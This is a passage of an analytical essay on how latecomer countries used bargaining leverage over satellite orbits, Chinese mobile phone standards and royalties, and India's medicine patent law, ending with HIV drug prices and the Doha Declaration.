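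Latecomers could also face higher costs. Levin explains in *Latecomer Cost Handicap* that rain weakens signals in the higher frequency bands, so satellites there need more power. Moving up from the lowest satellite band could triple costs even after technical improvements, though another estimate put the penalty at no more than 30%. Latecomers also benefited from the pioneers' work. INTELSAT's investment cost per circuit fell from $32,500 a year for its first satellite to $662 for the generation planned for 1986. In 1982 several developing countries proposed that richer ones leave the lowest band to them, but they withdrew the proposal when the richer countries resisted.

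In 1976 eight equatorial countries had tried a bolder approach. In the Bogotá Declaration they claimed the parts of the orbit above their territory, arguing that the orbit depends on the earth's gravity and that no treaty defined where outer space begins. Zdravic gives several reasons why the claim failed. The gravity that holds a satellite in orbit comes from the whole earth, not just the country below it. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bars states from claiming territory in space, and about 80 objects had already gone into the orbit before anyone protested. The great majority of states, including every major space power, rejected the claim. The eight countries also could not enforce it, since satellite operators did not need their permission or help.

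### Positions reserved in advance

Latecomers had more leverage in the ITU. Each member has one vote, and even the leading space powers need other countries to respect their frequencies, because interference affects everyone. In 1977 an ITU conference gave countries in Europe, Africa, Asia and Australasia their own positions and channels for broadcasting television directly to homes. A 1983 conference did the same for the Americas. A third, held in two sessions in 1985 and 1988, reserved at least one position for each member to use for ordinary telephone and data services. These plans were exceptions to the rule of first come, first served, and covered only certain frequencies. The leading space powers gave up little, since they were not yet using most of those frequencies commercially.

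Few countries used their reservations quickly. France, West Germany, Britain and Japan were among the few that put broadcasting satellites into their 1977 positions in the 1980s. Washburn, who had worked on the 1983 plan for the Americas, said two years later that there was little activity there. Only one of the eight American companies that had applied to broadcast by satellite was still actively pursuing it. If companies in the richest market could not make the service profitable, poorer countries had even less reason to try. Many could lease spare INTELSAT capacity cheaply for telephone services, which Levin thought might be all they needed at the time.

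The reservations had some value even though they were little used, because they kept places in orbit for countries that were not ready. A country did not have to launch a satellite early to avoid finding its part of the orbit full. Critics argued that detailed plans would lock in the technology of the day, and Levin suggested that reserving positions might encourage richer countries to rush to occupy the rest. The greater limitation was that a reserved position came without a satellite, a rocket or customers. A poor country that wanted telephone service in the 1980s gained more from INTELSAT's obligation to charge all users the same rate for the same service.

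## Mobile phones: China and the technical standards

China bought its first mobile networks abroad, but unlike the signatories of the Bogotá Declaration, it had a market that foreign suppliers badly wanted. It had 85 million mobile subscribers at the end of 2000 and 641 million by the end of 2008. Its government tried several ways to use this market to gain influence over technical standards for phones, with mixed results.

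### How a standard gives power

A phone works only if it follows the same technical standard as the network, which specifies such things as how phones encode calls and how base stations respond. Engineers from competing companies write most of the standard, and many of those companies hold patents on the methods they propose. A patent is standard-essential if manufacturers cannot comply with the standard without using it. Before the standard exists, the patented method competes with other ways of doing the same job. Afterwards, every maker of compliant phones needs a licence, and the patent's owner can charge a royalty on each phone sold.

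Standards bodies try to limit this power by asking members to promise "fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory" (FRAND) terms. The promise is vague, and companies have spent years in court over it.

Two manufacturers that own essential patents can also exchange licences, with the one that has the weaker collection paying the difference. Around 1987, Motorola owned nearly 60 of the 130 patents in GSM, the European standard for second-generation (2G) phones. According to *Chinese Experience with Global 3G Standard-Setting* (Whalley, Zhou and An, 2009), Motorola would exchange licences only with companies whose patents it wanted.

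Nokia, the Finnish phone maker, later used its own patents to bargain with Qualcomm, an American chip designer that earned about a third of its revenue from licensing. When the two settled in 2008, an analyst assumed that Nokia would pay 2% of the price of each phone instead of the more usual 5%, and estimated that it would owe up to $400 million the next year on 100 million phones. At 5%, it would have owed up to $1 billion.

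A company with no patents to trade pays the full royalty. *Diminishing Returns to High-Tech Standards Wars* (Marukawa 2014) reports that Japanese manufacturers, which had taken no part in creating GSM, paid 6–10% of the price of each handset to those that had. They also found it hard to keep up with technical details that the insiders knew first.

### What China paid for imported networks

In the first generation, China and most of its neighbours bought American or Scandinavian systems. In 1993 China's operators chose GSM for the second generation (2G). By 2002 GSM had three-quarters of the world's 2G subscribers, largely because 26 European countries had backed it from the start.

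Estimates of what Chinese manufacturers paid in royalties vary widely. ITU's *China and Hong Kong SAR 3G Case Study*, written around 2001, put GSM patent fees at 3–30% and listed only 17 companies as owners. In 2006 China's science minister claimed that Chinese firms paid foreign patent holders 20–40% of the price of every phone or computer. But people at Chinese handset companies told Marukawa that their firms paid nothing for GSM, because the patent holders tacitly exempted firms that did not export. If so, the royalties mainly hindered exports. The patent holders had good reason not to press for payment in China, since several of them also sold equipment there.

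The equipment was expensive, and China spent billions of dollars importing it. The government obtained technology in return for access to the Chinese market. When the Shanghai Bell joint venture began making telephone exchanges in 1984, for example, the terms specified what its Belgian partner had to teach the Chinese side. Domestic suppliers of mobile equipment had no sales in 1998 and only 10–12% of the market in 2000, but their competition forced foreign suppliers to cut prices. The Chinese ministry estimated that this saved the operators 15 billion yuan, about $1.8 billion, in two years.

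Protection worked less well for handsets. From 1999, the government licensed manufacturers, kept out new foreign ones and made those already present export most of their output. Chinese brands' share of the home market rose from 3% in 1999 to 55% in 2003, then fell below half as Nokia and others undercut them. Officials concluded that they needed control of the "core technology", which meant helping to set the standards.

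### WAPI

The first major confrontation was over Wi-Fi, the wireless link that connects computers to a local network. In May 2003 China issued standards that would make its own encryption method, WAPI, compulsory in all Wi-Fi equipment sold in the country. Foreign companies could get the technology only by working with one of about two dozen Chinese firms chosen by the government, so they would have depended on potential competitors for permission to sell. The government cited security, but *China's WAPI Policy* (Cromer, 2005) found it unclear whether WAPI was any safer than Wi-Fi.

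American manufacturers first tried to resolve the matter with Chinese technical officials, then turned to their own government. In March 2004 the State Department, the Commerce Department and the trade representative's office sent a joint letter to two Chinese vice premiers. At trade talks the following month, China postponed the requirement indefinitely. In return, according to The Register's *China agrees to drop WAPI wireless sec spec* (2004), the two sides were to work on fitting WAPI into international standards. The international standards bodies did not accept it.

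WAPI was poorly timed because manufacturers around the world were already building Wi-Fi equipment and would have had to change products that worked. It also affected a whole American industry at once, which made it easy for its companies to unite against the standard.

### TD-SCDMA

Each new generation of mobile technology is the kind of opening that Pérez described, because standards bodies choose new methods and the old patents matter less. *Chinese institutions and standardization* (Kshetri, Palvia and Dai, 2011) quotes an executive at a joint venture in Shanghai who said of the Chinese in 2002, "If they miss 3G, they will have to wait 15 more years."

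When the ITU called for third-generation (3G) proposals in 1997, China at first only formed a team to evaluate others' proposals. Its own proposal was based on work by CWill, a company that two Chinese engineers had founded in Texas. Their antenna impressed a visiting delegation from the Chinese telecommunications ministry, and the ministry offered them money if they formed a joint venture with one of its institutes. The institute submitted the design, TD-SCDMA, on the deadline, 29 June 1998. Of the 16 proposals, it was the only one from a developing country.

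TD-SCDMA's two main rivals were W-CDMA, which European and Japanese companies backed, and the American CDMA2000. Both rivals use separate frequencies for traffic to and from the phone. TD-SCDMA uses one frequency and switches rapidly between the two directions, so a network can give more time to downloads when people receive more than they send.

The ITU had hoped for a single world standard, but the two main camps would not compromise. In November 1999 it approved five standards, including China's TD-SCDMA, which it endorsed again in May 2000. China also had the support of Siemens, the German manufacturer, whose similar design had lost a contest in Europe. Whalley and colleagues could not tell which of China's tactics had secured the approval. The deadlock between the two main camps probably helped most, because a third standard did them little harm. An ITU endorsement does not oblige any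 operator to buy the technology, whereas WAPI would have been compulsory for every foreign manufacturer in the Chinese market.

China then used its control of the home market to give the new standard a head start. In 2002 it assigned 155 megahertz of radio spectrum to TD-SCDMA and 60 to each of its rivals. The ministry set up a fund of 700 million yuan for manufacturers, who passed the money to Datang, the state company leading the project, as licence fees. Most importantly, the government withheld licences for all 3G services until TD-SCDMA was ready. Tests in 2005 found faults in the phone chips, and the government did not issue the licences until January 2009, eight years after W-CDMA service began in Japan.

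By 2009 China could no longer reserve the whole market for its own technology. In the 2004 trade talks, it had announced steps towards a "technology neutral" approach to new wireless standards, according to the Office of the US Trade Representative. The 2009 licences partly followed that approach, giving China Unicom W-CDMA and China Telecom CDMA2000. But the government assigned China's own standard, TD-SCDMA, to China Mobile, by far the largest operator, which had wanted W-CDMA because it would work easily with its existing GSM network.

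### TD-LTE

In the fourth generation, the two main camps adopted the same technology, LTE. China promoted TD-LTE, a version that, like the country's third-generation standard, sends and receives on one frequency. It was similar enough to ordinary LTE that a phone could use both. China Mobile's handsets worked on five kinds of network, so customers on a minority standard were no longer cut off from other networks.

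TD-LTE spread more widely abroad than TD-SCDMA had. By October 2013, 23 operators in 18 countries had adopted it, though ordinary LTE had 260 operators in 95 countries by the end of the year. China licensed all three of its operators to use TD-LTE, and China Mobile began service that December. According to GSMA Intelligence, the research arm of the operators' trade association, the company had reportedly upgraded some 200,000 TD-SCDMA base stations for the launch, so some of its 3G spending also served its 4G network.

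### The Qualcomm decision

In 2015 China used the size of its market more directly. Its economic planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, also enforced part of the country's competition law. After a 14-month investigation, it fined Qualcomm 6.088 billion yuan, about $975 million, for abusing its position in patents and chips. The fine was the largest in Chinese corporate history, according to Reuters' *Qualcomm pays $975 million, resolves China antitrust dispute* (2015).

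The company also had to change its terms for phones sold for use in China. Domain-b's *Qualcomm fined record $975 mn in China anti-trust probe* (2015) reported that it could charge 5% on 3G phones and 3.5% on 4G phones, but only on 65% of the net selling price. On a 4G phone selling for 1,000 yuan, the royalty would be 22.75 yuan instead of 35 yuan on the full price. Qualcomm could no longer insist on payment for expired patents or demand free licences to its customers' patents. The end of free licences was worth more to companies such as Huawei and ZTE, China's two largest telecommunications manufacturers, because they had patents to license.

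The fine was 8% of Qualcomm's 2013 revenue in China of 76.1 billion yuan (roughly $12 billion), or about a month's sales there. Leaving the country would have cost far more. In *Qualcomm's $975 Million China Settlement*, lawyers at Crowell & Moring asked whether the agency was correcting abuses or pursuing industrial policy. It was probably doing both, since a ban on charging for expired patents is ordinary competition law, but a lower royalty base mainly helps phone makers. The decision left Qualcomm with much of its power. Royalties still depended on the price of the whole phone, as Beijing Review (2015) pointed out, and the company could refuse to sell chips to customers without a licence.

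The decision applied to one company's conduct under Chinese law, and China did not need a rival technology to enforce it. Unlike WAPI, it did not require anyone to redesign a product.

### Was TD-SCDMA worth the delay?

The case against TD-SCDMA starts with its cost, which Caixin's *China Mobile's Dead End on the 3G Highway* (2014) put at about 200 billion yuan in total investment by China Mobile. It also had few customers at first. A consultancy with ties to the ministry had forecast 34 million subscribers in 2010, but there were only 8 million by the end of April that year. Marukawa's *Chinese Innovations in Mobile Telecommunications* (2010) found that even that number included data cards and home telephones that China Mobile gave away. At the end of 2012, China Mobile had 71% of the country's 2G subscribers but only 38% of its 3G subscribers, partly because few phones worked on its 3G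 network.

TD-SCDMA did not free China from foreign patents either. Siemens held more than a fifth of the related patents that companies had filed in China by 2006, and Qualcomm intended to collect royalties on TD-SCDMA as well. Marukawa objects more broadly that China had learned the lesson of the 1990s too late. Owning a standard mattered less once cheap chips let one phone work on several networks. Apple became one of the largest smartphone makers without having helped to create any of the standards.

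The eight-year wait probably harmed consumers less than its length suggests. European operators bid so much for 3G licences that some handed them back, and the European market only began to grow in the second half of 2006. By that measure, Chinese customers missed a little over two years of a service that many people elsewhere had started using. This does not reduce the cost to China Mobile, which had to build a network it did not want.

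Supporters argue that TD-SCDMA served as training. Chinese officials had little experience of standards committees before 1997, and they learned from the project how proposals succeed. It also gave work to Chinese chip designers, including Spreadtrum, which produced a chip that worked on both GSM and TD-SCDMA networks. In 2009, Whalley and colleagues considered the standard commercially unproven but thought the experience would help with later standards.

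Chinese companies were among the main contributors to the fifth-generation (5G) standards. A 2024 study by a Chinese state institute gave Huawei 12.42% of effective essential patents, ahead of Qualcomm with 9.43% and the South Korean company LG with 8.25%; ZTE came fifth, according to ip fray (2025), a publication on patent disputes. LexisNexis' *Who Is Leading the 5G Patent Race?* (2026) ranks Huawei first for both granted patent families and technical proposals, but puts Qualcomm ahead on a measure of patent value. These counts are a rough guide because companies declare their own patents essential and nobody checks most of the declarations. LexisNexis puts total royalties for mobile technology at $15 billion a year or more, so each percentage point is worth about $150 million a year.

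Huawei's success is weak evidence for the training argument. The company had been investing in CDMA, the American 2G technology, since 1996. It first put its 3G money into W-CDMA and CDMA2000 and left TD-SCDMA to Datang, which is not among the top six patent holders in the state institute's ranking. The argument is stronger for ZTE, which won about 45% of China Mobile's first large TD-SCDMA contract in 2007, and for TD-LTE, which built directly on the TD-SCDMA work. China might well have become a major holder of 5G patents without TD-SCDMA, though probably with fewer companies taking part.

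### Restrictions on Huawei

Other governments came to see Huawei's networks as a security risk. Sweden banned its equipment from 5G networks in 2020, and an appeals court upheld the ban in 2022. American carriers had to remove Huawei and ZTE equipment, and 181 of them asked for a total of $5.6 billion in compensation, about three times what Congress had set aside.

China retaliated against the Swedish manufacturer Ericsson. The Wire China's *The 5G Fracture* (2022) reported that Ericsson had 11% of China's 5G network construction in 2020, before the ban, but that China later left it and Nokia out of a major tender. Ericsson earned nearly 17 times as much in China as in Sweden in 2020, which gave Beijing leverage over the company, but the Swedish government kept its ban. By 2025, Ericsson and Nokia together had 3% of the Chinese market, according to IEEE ComSoc's *China's telecom industry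 rapid growth in 2025 eludes Nokia and Ericsson*. Chinese manufacturers gained sales at home while losing them abroad.

Chinese companies kept their patents despite the bans. A phone maker still needs a licence for a company's essential patents in any country where they are valid, even if that country bars the company's network equipment. Chinese courts have also begun to set worldwide royalty terms. On 1 May 2026 a court in Chongqing and the English High Court each did so in a dispute between Samsung and ZTE and reached different results, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *Competing Global FRAND Determinations* (2026).

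American controls on chips did more damage to Huawei's phone business. The United States restricted sales to the company in 2019, and in 2020 it extended the rules to chips that foreign factories made with American technology, an approach it later applied to AI chips. Huawei's phone sales fell sharply. In 2021 the company released a flagship phone that could not connect to 5G networks, even though Huawei held the most declared 5G patents. It began selling 5G phones again in 2023, using a processor made in a Chinese factory.

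## Medicines: India's patent law

China's phone makers had to bargain over royalties because foreign companies held patents in China. India avoided this problem in medicines for more than thirty years by refusing to grant product patents on them.

Developing a new medicine takes years of research and trials, but once it is on sale a good chemist can often make the same molecule cheaply. The company that developed it therefore relies on patents to stop competitors from selling copies. A product patent covers the molecule, however it is made. A process patent covers one method of making it, so a rival that finds another method can sell the same medicine.

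### Patents on methods only

Independent India inherited a 1911 law from British rule that granted sixteen-year patents on both products and the methods of making them. In 1959 a judge, N. Rajagopala Ayyangar, reported that foreigners had taken about nine out of ten Indian patents in the 1930s, and that independence had barely changed the ratio. He recommended Germany's system of allowing patents only on the methods of making chemicals, which Japan, Mexico and several other countries had also adopted. According to the Supreme Court of India's judgment in *Novartis AG versus Union of India & Others* (2013), hardly any country except the United States then allowed unrestricted patents on medicines.

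The Patents Act of 1970, which took effect in April 1972, followed this advice. A company could patent only one method of making each medicine, and the patent lasted at most seven years, compared with fourteen for inventions other than food and medicine. Anyone could use the patented method under a "licence of right" by paying a royalty of at most 4%. A. V. Ganesan, later India's chief trade negotiator, writes in *The Making of the TRIPS Agreement* (Watal and Taubman, 2015) that patent owners also had to prove in court that a rival had infringed their rights. That was difficult when the evidence was inside the rival's factory.

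Indian firms chose medicines that had already proved safe and sold well in rich countries, and worked out their own ways of making them. They usually had a version on sale within three to five years of the launch abroad, at a fraction of the price. Other policies helped too. The government made firms produce medicines from basic chemicals instead of finishing imported ingredients, set up state-owned drug companies, controlled many prices, and pressed foreign companies to reduce their shareholdings. The Supreme Court reproduced the economist Sudip Chaudhuri's figures on how the market changed:

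| Year | Foreign companies' share | Indian companies' share |
|---|---|---|
| 1952 | 38% | 62% |
| 1970 | 68% | 32% |
| 1980 | 50% | 50% |
| 1991 | 40% | 60% |
| 2004 | 23% | 77% |

Before 1970 India had strong patents but no industry able to develop new drugs. Patents mattered little while most medicines were old. After the Second World War foreign companies introduced new drugs quickly, and Indian firms could neither legally copy them nor invent alternatives, so their market share fell by almost half. Chaudhuri also blames an unsupportive industrial policy, and patents were not the only thing that changed in the 1970s. Still, comparing India across periods avoids many of the differences that complicate comparisons between countries.

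India was a net exporter of medicines by 1988–89. Its surplus was only 4.4% of its pharmaceutical exports that year but more than 75% by the early 2000s. The United States, which has the toughest regulators, became its largest customer.

All this was legal. The main patent treaty, the Paris Convention, let countries refuse patents on medicines, as the South Centre's *History of the Negotiations of the TRIPS Agreement* (2025) explains, and India did not join it until 1998 anyway. *The Introduction of Pharmaceutical Product Patents in India* reports that almost fifty developing countries had no drug patents in the late 1980s and early 1990s, when governments were negotiating new world trade rules.

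### How the United States linked patents to trade

Section 301 of the US Trade Act of 1974 lets the American government retaliate against countries whose practices it considers unfair to its exporters. A 1988 law added an annual review, called Special 301, of how well other countries protect patents, copyrights and trademarks. India was on the review's priority watch list from 1989, and in the worst category from 1991 to 1994, mainly because it did not grant product patents on medicines.

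Clothing exporters had the most to fear of any Indian firms, and they asked why they should suffer for something they had not done. India's drug makers could manage without American help, but its clothing makers needed American customers. By linking the two industries, the United States greatly weakened India's outside option.

The United States and Japan also wanted patent rules in the Uruguay Round, the trade talks that began in 1986 under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT). Ministers had agreed on an ambiguous mandate for the talks. India and Brazil led the countries that thought it covered only issues such as trade in counterfeit goods, and wanted the World Intellectual Property Organization, a United Nations agency, to handle other intellectual property issues. That agency's treaties had no effective means of enforcement, but a country could respond to a breach of a trade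 agreement with tariffs.

They held this position until April 1989, when India and the others agreed to negotiate on standards for patents. The columnist Inder Malhotra called the day of the decision a "Black Wednesday for India". Ganesan accepts that American pressure was the main reason for the decision, but adds that India had begun to want closer ties with the world economy and expected other developing countries to give way soon. Brazil's negotiator, Piragibe Tarragô, recalls in the same book that many of them hoped for concessions on farm goods and textiles in return. Each member had its own reasons to defect, as in Guzmán's account of countries competing for investors.

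India was also poorly prepared. Jayashree Watal, who represented the country in 1989 and 1990, told the South Centre (2025) that the government did not begin serious analysis until May 1989, a month after it had agreed to discuss patent standards. It had refused to do so for two and a half years. The text was almost final by December 1990, which left India about nineteen months to influence most of the standards. Earlier preparation would probably not have saved the ban on product patents, which was the main American grievance, but it might have won better terms on the details.

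India did argue its case once it joined the negotiations. In July 1989, according to the trade news service SUNS (1989), its delegate pointed out that leading industrial countries had themselves denied product patents on medicines until very recently. India's greatest success was on compulsory licences, which let someone else make a patented product without the owner's consent. The industrial countries wanted to allow them only in a few narrow circumstances. Watal pointed out that American government agencies regularly used patented inventions without involving the owners. The final text let governments choose their grounds for a licence, provided they considered each case on its merits.

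Pressure continued after the 1989 concession. In April 1992, President Bush's *Proclamation 6425* (1992) suspended duty-free treatment for certain Indian goods, citing the protection of intellectual property. The suspension covered chemicals and medicines, and The Pharma Letter's *India, Taiwan, Thailand on US trade list* reported a local estimate that it would cost India about $60 million.

By then Arthur Dunkel, the head of GATT, had drafted a complete agreement covering farm goods, textiles, services, patents and dispute settlement. Countries had to accept all of it or none. India was in a poor position to refuse because it had only about $2 billion in foreign reserves in 1991 and had just begun opening its economy. It also wanted the new disputes system, under which members would need the organisation's permission to retaliate. Ganesan's government judged that common rules, even unfavourable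 ones, were better than facing the United States alone. Gruber's argument about why countries join arrangements they dislike fits this choice well, since India could no longer keep things as they had been before 1989.

### Ten years' grace

The patent agreement, known as TRIPS, came into force on 1 January 1995 along with the World Trade Organization (WTO). It requires 20-year patents on products and processes in nearly all fields of technology. Developing countries had to comply with most of it from 2000, but those that still did not allow product patents on medicines then had until 2005 to introduce them.

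As a condition of the ten years, India had to accept patent applications for medicines from 1995 and keep them in a "mailbox" until it could examine them. If another member had patented and approved one of these medicines, India also had to give its owner exclusive marketing rights for up to five years once Indian regulators had approved it.

Ganesan would have preferred a clean break after five years with no mailbox, and the table compares the two options.

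| Date of patent application | Terms India accepted | Ganesan's alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Before 1995 | Free to copy permanently | Free to copy permanently |
| 1995–1999 | Mailbox, with a patent possible from 2005 | Free to copy permanently |
| 2000–2004 | Mailbox, with a patent possible from 2005 | Patent possible immediately |
| From 2005 | Patent possible immediately | Patent possible immediately |

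Ganesan estimated that the five-year alternative would have let Indian firms copy about 200 more medicines. The government chose ten years because it thought five were too few to change the law and win over the public.

Ganesan is too harsh in complaining that the mailbox left India without a single day of transition for medicines. The Americans argued in the talks that a medicine took at least seven or eight years to reach the market, so few of those in the mailbox would have been on sale before about 2002. Until 2005, Indian firms could copy even these unless the owner obtained exclusive marketing rights, and Ganesan had heard of only one application for such rights. The United States had first asked for exclusive rights on all medicines patented since 1986, which would have been far worse for India. Switzerland proposed the mailbox as a milder alternative, and the European Community supported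 it as a compromise.

India struggled to meet even these terms. A temporary decree set up the mailbox on the last day of 1994, but it lapsed in March 1995 and parliament did not replace it. The United States complained to the WTO and won its case on appeal in December 1997, and the European Community won a similar one in 1998. India had wanted the disputes system for protection, and although the system worked against it in these cases, it also replaced immediate American retaliation with a legal process. The Office of the US Trade Representative's *Determination Under Section 304 of the Trade Act of 1974* (1998), issued in May, announced that the office was ending its own case and would monitor what India did. Parliament passed the mailbox law in 1999 and made it effective from 1995.

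### The 2005 law and the Novartis case

The government met the 2005 deadline with another temporary decree, which would lapse on 31 March. Parliament had to pass a permanent law by then, or India could have faced trade sanctions. Opposition members feared high prices, and foreign governments and UN agencies worried about supplies of cheap HIV drugs. To get the law through, the government negotiated with some opposition parties and agreed to strengthen the law's safeguards. Parliament passed it on 23 March. The deadline that foreign governments had imposed on India thus gave critics at home some leverage over the law's terms.

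The law allowed product patents on medicines, but it also let people oppose a patent before it was granted. Its most important safeguard, Section 3(d), was aimed at what critics call evergreening, in which a company patents a molecule, then patents a new salt or crystal of it ten years later to try to keep competitors away for thirty years instead of twenty. Under Section 3(d), a new form of a known substance does not count as an invention unless it is more effective than the known one.

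The main test was Gleevec, a leukaemia drug made by the Swiss company Novartis. Novartis had applied for an American patent on the underlying molecule, imatinib, in 1993, too early for India's mailbox. In 1998 it applied in India for a patent on one crystal form of an imatinib salt. India granted exclusive marketing rights on this form in 2003, and Novartis charged about 120,000 rupees a month for the drug. Members of parliament heard that Indian copies cost 8,000 to 10,000 rupees.

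The patent office rejected the application in 2006, and an appeal board rejected it again in 2009. Novartis argued before the Supreme Court that the crystals flowed better, were more stable and absorbed less moisture. The judges held that a medicine's "efficacy" meant its effect on the disease, so advantages in manufacture and storage did not count. Novartis also had a study in which rats absorbed about 30% more of the drug from the crystals than from plain imatinib. But the company had not compared the crystals with the salt they were made from, which the court considered already known. It also had not shown that better absorption would make the drug work better in patients.

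The court dismissed the claim in 2013, but said that Section 3(d) still allowed patents on some improvements to existing medicines. It did not decide whether making a drug safer would count as making it more effective.

The appeal board had taken the price of Gleevec into account, but the Supreme Court decided the case on patentability. This reasoning makes Section 3(d) easier to defend as part of the patent system, since TRIPS requires an "inventive step" without defining it in detail. Novartis had challenged the section's constitutionality and its compatibility with TRIPS in an Indian court, lost in 2007, and did not appeal.

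### The Nexavar licence

For medicines with valid patents, India could still use compulsory licences. It granted its first in March 2012 to the Indian company Natco for Nexavar, a kidney and liver cancer drug made by Germany's Bayer. Bayer charged 280,428 rupees ($5,608) for a month's supply. BioCentury's *India grants compulsory license for Nexavar* reported that Natco could charge no more than 8,880 rupees ($177), 97% less. Natco had to make the drug in India, treat at least 600 needy patients a year for free, and pay Bayer a 6% royalty. BioSpectrum's *IPAB upholds Nexavar compulsory license* (2013) reported that the appeal board raised the royalty to 7%.

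At Natco's maximum price, the 7% royalty came to about 620 rupees a month for each patient. Bayer would have needed about 450 Natco patients to earn as much as it did from one of its own. But the patent office had found that Bayer was supplying only slightly more than 2% of eligible patients. According to White & Case's *Indian Patent Office Grants Compulsory License*, the office judged whether the price was reasonable mainly by what the public could afford.

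The office also objected that Bayer did not manufacture the drug in India. This was its weakest reason, because TRIPS forbids discrimination between imported and locally made products. The poor supply and high price were better grounds, since the agreement did not limit the reasons a government could give. Bayer challenged the licence in the Bombay High Court (2014), which upheld it, and the Supreme Court declined to interfere, according to the legal blog IPForte.

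The licence was useful because Natco could make the drug. The 1970 law had helped create firms with that ability, so India kept some of the leverage it had gained from being free to copy drugs, even after that freedom ended.

### Did weak patents hold back research?

One objection to the 1970 law is that companies have little reason to look for new medicines if others can copy them. India's record seems to support this. Ganesan, who defends much of the law, concedes that it did not lead Indian firms to discover drugs for the diseases that most affected India. Firms also copied only the foreign drugs they expected to sell, so just 72 of the 653 new medicines launched worldwide from 1983 to 1997 reached the Indian market.

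Strong patents had not produced much research either. Ayyangar concluded in 1959 that the 1911 law had failed in its main purpose of stimulating invention among Indians. Ganesan thinks Indian firms lacked the money for research and saw little profit in diseases of the poor. Patents do not solve the second problem, because the right to exclude competitors is worth little when patients cannot pay. Ganesan also cites a McKinsey study that found that poor infrastructure and restrictive rules on clinical trials did more than weak patents to keep global research out of India.

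The objection is more convincing for the world as a whole. India could copy new medicines because patients and governments elsewhere were paying for the research, and companies would develop fewer if every large market did the same. Novartis said the 2013 judgment "discourages innovative drug discovery", Intellectual Property Watch reported. But the case concerned a new form of a molecule that Novartis had already patented in richer countries, so it was a poor test of whether India rewarded real discoveries. Weak patents probably harmed India itself more as its firms became better at inventing medicines, and by 2015 Ganesan was calling TRIPS almost a "blessing in disguise" because it reassured foreign investors.

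### Trade agreements and American demands since 2024

India's recent trade agreements appear to have left the core of the 2005 law unchanged. India and the European Union finished negotiating the most ambitious one on 27 January 2026, but the European Commission's *EU-India Free Trade Agreement* (2026) says the texts may change before signature. The EU's summary, EEAS's *EU and India conclude landmark Free Trade Agreement*, says the agreement will provide strong protection for copyright, trademarks, designs, trade secrets and plant varieties, but does not mention patents.

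Two days after the talks ended, the Indian government said the agreement would not require it to change its intellectual property laws and that it had not accepted data exclusivity beyond TRIPS. Data exclusivity stops generic drug makers from relying on the original company's trial results for some years, so it can delay generics even when there is no patent.

Campaigners for access to medicines disagree. Mongabay India's *India-E.U. FTA makes big promises but leaves key questions unresolved* (2026) quotes one group saying that the EU's wording shows India has gone beyond the minimum that TRIPS requires. Another critic, Gopakumar, noted that India could still change its patent rules without amending the law, as it had under earlier agreements. This worry is reasonable because the rules govern matters such as how the patent office hears opponents of an application. India amended its rules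 in 2024, which the United States acknowledged two years later, according to IIPLA's *US maintains India on Priority Watch List over ongoing intellectual property disputes* (2026).

India may have protected its patent law partly by making tariff concessions. A trade lawyer at Pinsent Masons (2026) said that the EU would receive tariff cuts that India had given to no other partner, including Britain, which had recently reached its own agreement with India.

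The United States still wants India to change its patent law. In April 2026 the US Trade Representative kept India on its priority watch list, along with five other countries (USTR 2026). Outlook Business' *What the US Wants From India's Drug Patent System* reported that the dispute was still about Section 3(d) and data exclusivity, and that India insisted its law complied with WTO rules. In 2019 Washington ended India's remaining tariff preferences, which covered $5.6 billion of exports. Shriya Chauhan, writing for the Observer Research Foundation, an Indian think tank, traces that decision to disputes over farm and dairy markets and price controls on medical devices. The United States can still raise other tariffs, but it cannot repeat its 1992 threat to withdraw preferences unless it first restores them.

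## Three health emergencies: HIV, bird flu and Covid

India's freedom to copy medicines before 2005 also helped countries that had no drug industry, because they could threaten to buy Indian copies, as they did in the fight over HIV drugs. When bird flu spread, Indonesia had virus samples that foreign laboratories needed. During the Covid pandemic, poorer countries had too few alternative suppliers and no samples that others still needed, so they asked the WTO to suspend its patent rules.

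### HIV: an Indian price

From 1996, doctors in rich countries could keep people with HIV alive on a combination of three drugs, which cost $10,000 or more a year per patient. Most people with the virus lived in Africa, where almost nobody could pay that. In February 2001 the Indian company Cipla offered a similar combination to the charity Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF) for $350 a year, and to governments for $600.

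Patent owners had already begun to offer discounts in poor countries, negotiating with one government at a time. Cipla's public offer gave every government a price to compare with those discounts. But a government could legally buy the copies only if the drugs were not patented in its country or if it overrode the patents, so the dispute became whether poor countries were allowed to override patents.

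In 1997 South Africa passed a law that let its health minister authorise parallel imports, which are branded medicines that the manufacturer has sold more cheaply in another country. About forty drug companies and their trade association sued to block the law. The United States put South Africa on the same kind of watch list as India and withheld some trade preferences, but backed down in 1999 after AIDS activists disrupted Vice President Al Gore's campaign events.

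The case came to trial in March 2001, a month after Cipla's offer. More than four million South Africans had HIV, and the companies would have had to defend their prices in open court against a patients' group, the Treatment Action Campaign. They withdrew in April. Africa accounted for only about 1% of world drug sales, so they had little revenue at stake. They had sued mainly to prevent a precedent, and the case was damaging their reputation in their main markets. But the government did not start treating patients widely in public clinics until 2004, partly because President Thabo Mbeki doubted that HIV caused AIDS.

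Brazil bargained over individual drugs. In 1996 it had promised free treatment to everyone with HIV, so it was a large and reliable customer, and its state laboratories already made older HIV drugs that were not patented in Brazil. In 2001 the health minister, José Serra, threatened to issue compulsory licences so that those laboratories could copy patented drugs too. The American company Merck cut the prices of two drugs by more than half, and the Swiss company Roche cut the price of another by 40%.

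Brazil did not carry out the threat until 2007, when Merck was charging $1.59 a day for its drug efavirenz. Merck offered a 30% discount, but Brazil issued a licence and bought Indian copies for about $0.45 a day, saving roughly $416 a year per patient compared with the old price. Brazil's own laboratory did not deliver the drug until 2009, which suggests that the threat had depended on India's factories as well as Brazil's.

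### The Doha Declaration

African governments wanted the WTO to confirm that TRIPS, its patent agreement, allowed such measures. Ministers took up the question in Doha, Qatar, in November 2001. A group of 71 African, Caribbean and Pacific countries wanted the wording "nothing in the TRIPS Agreement shall prevent" governments from protecting public health, which MSF and other campaign groups supported in a joint statement (MSF, 2001). The United States and Switzerland, which had large drug industries, wanted narrower wording.

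The ministers agreed after an all-night session. The final text, the WTO's *Declaration on the TRIPS Agreement and Public Health* (2001), states that TRIPS "does not and should not prevent" such measures. The first version could have worked as an exemption from the agreement, but the final text explains how to interpret it.

Lewis, reporting for the news service SciDev.Net, wrote that a failure to agree on medicines had threatened the outcome of the whole Doha meeting. The richer countries wanted to launch a new round of trade talks, which they had failed to do in Seattle in 1999. Because the WTO takes decisions by consensus, the poorer countries could hold up that larger deal. In the 1980s, by contrast, the United States had used India's clothing exports to get its way on patents.

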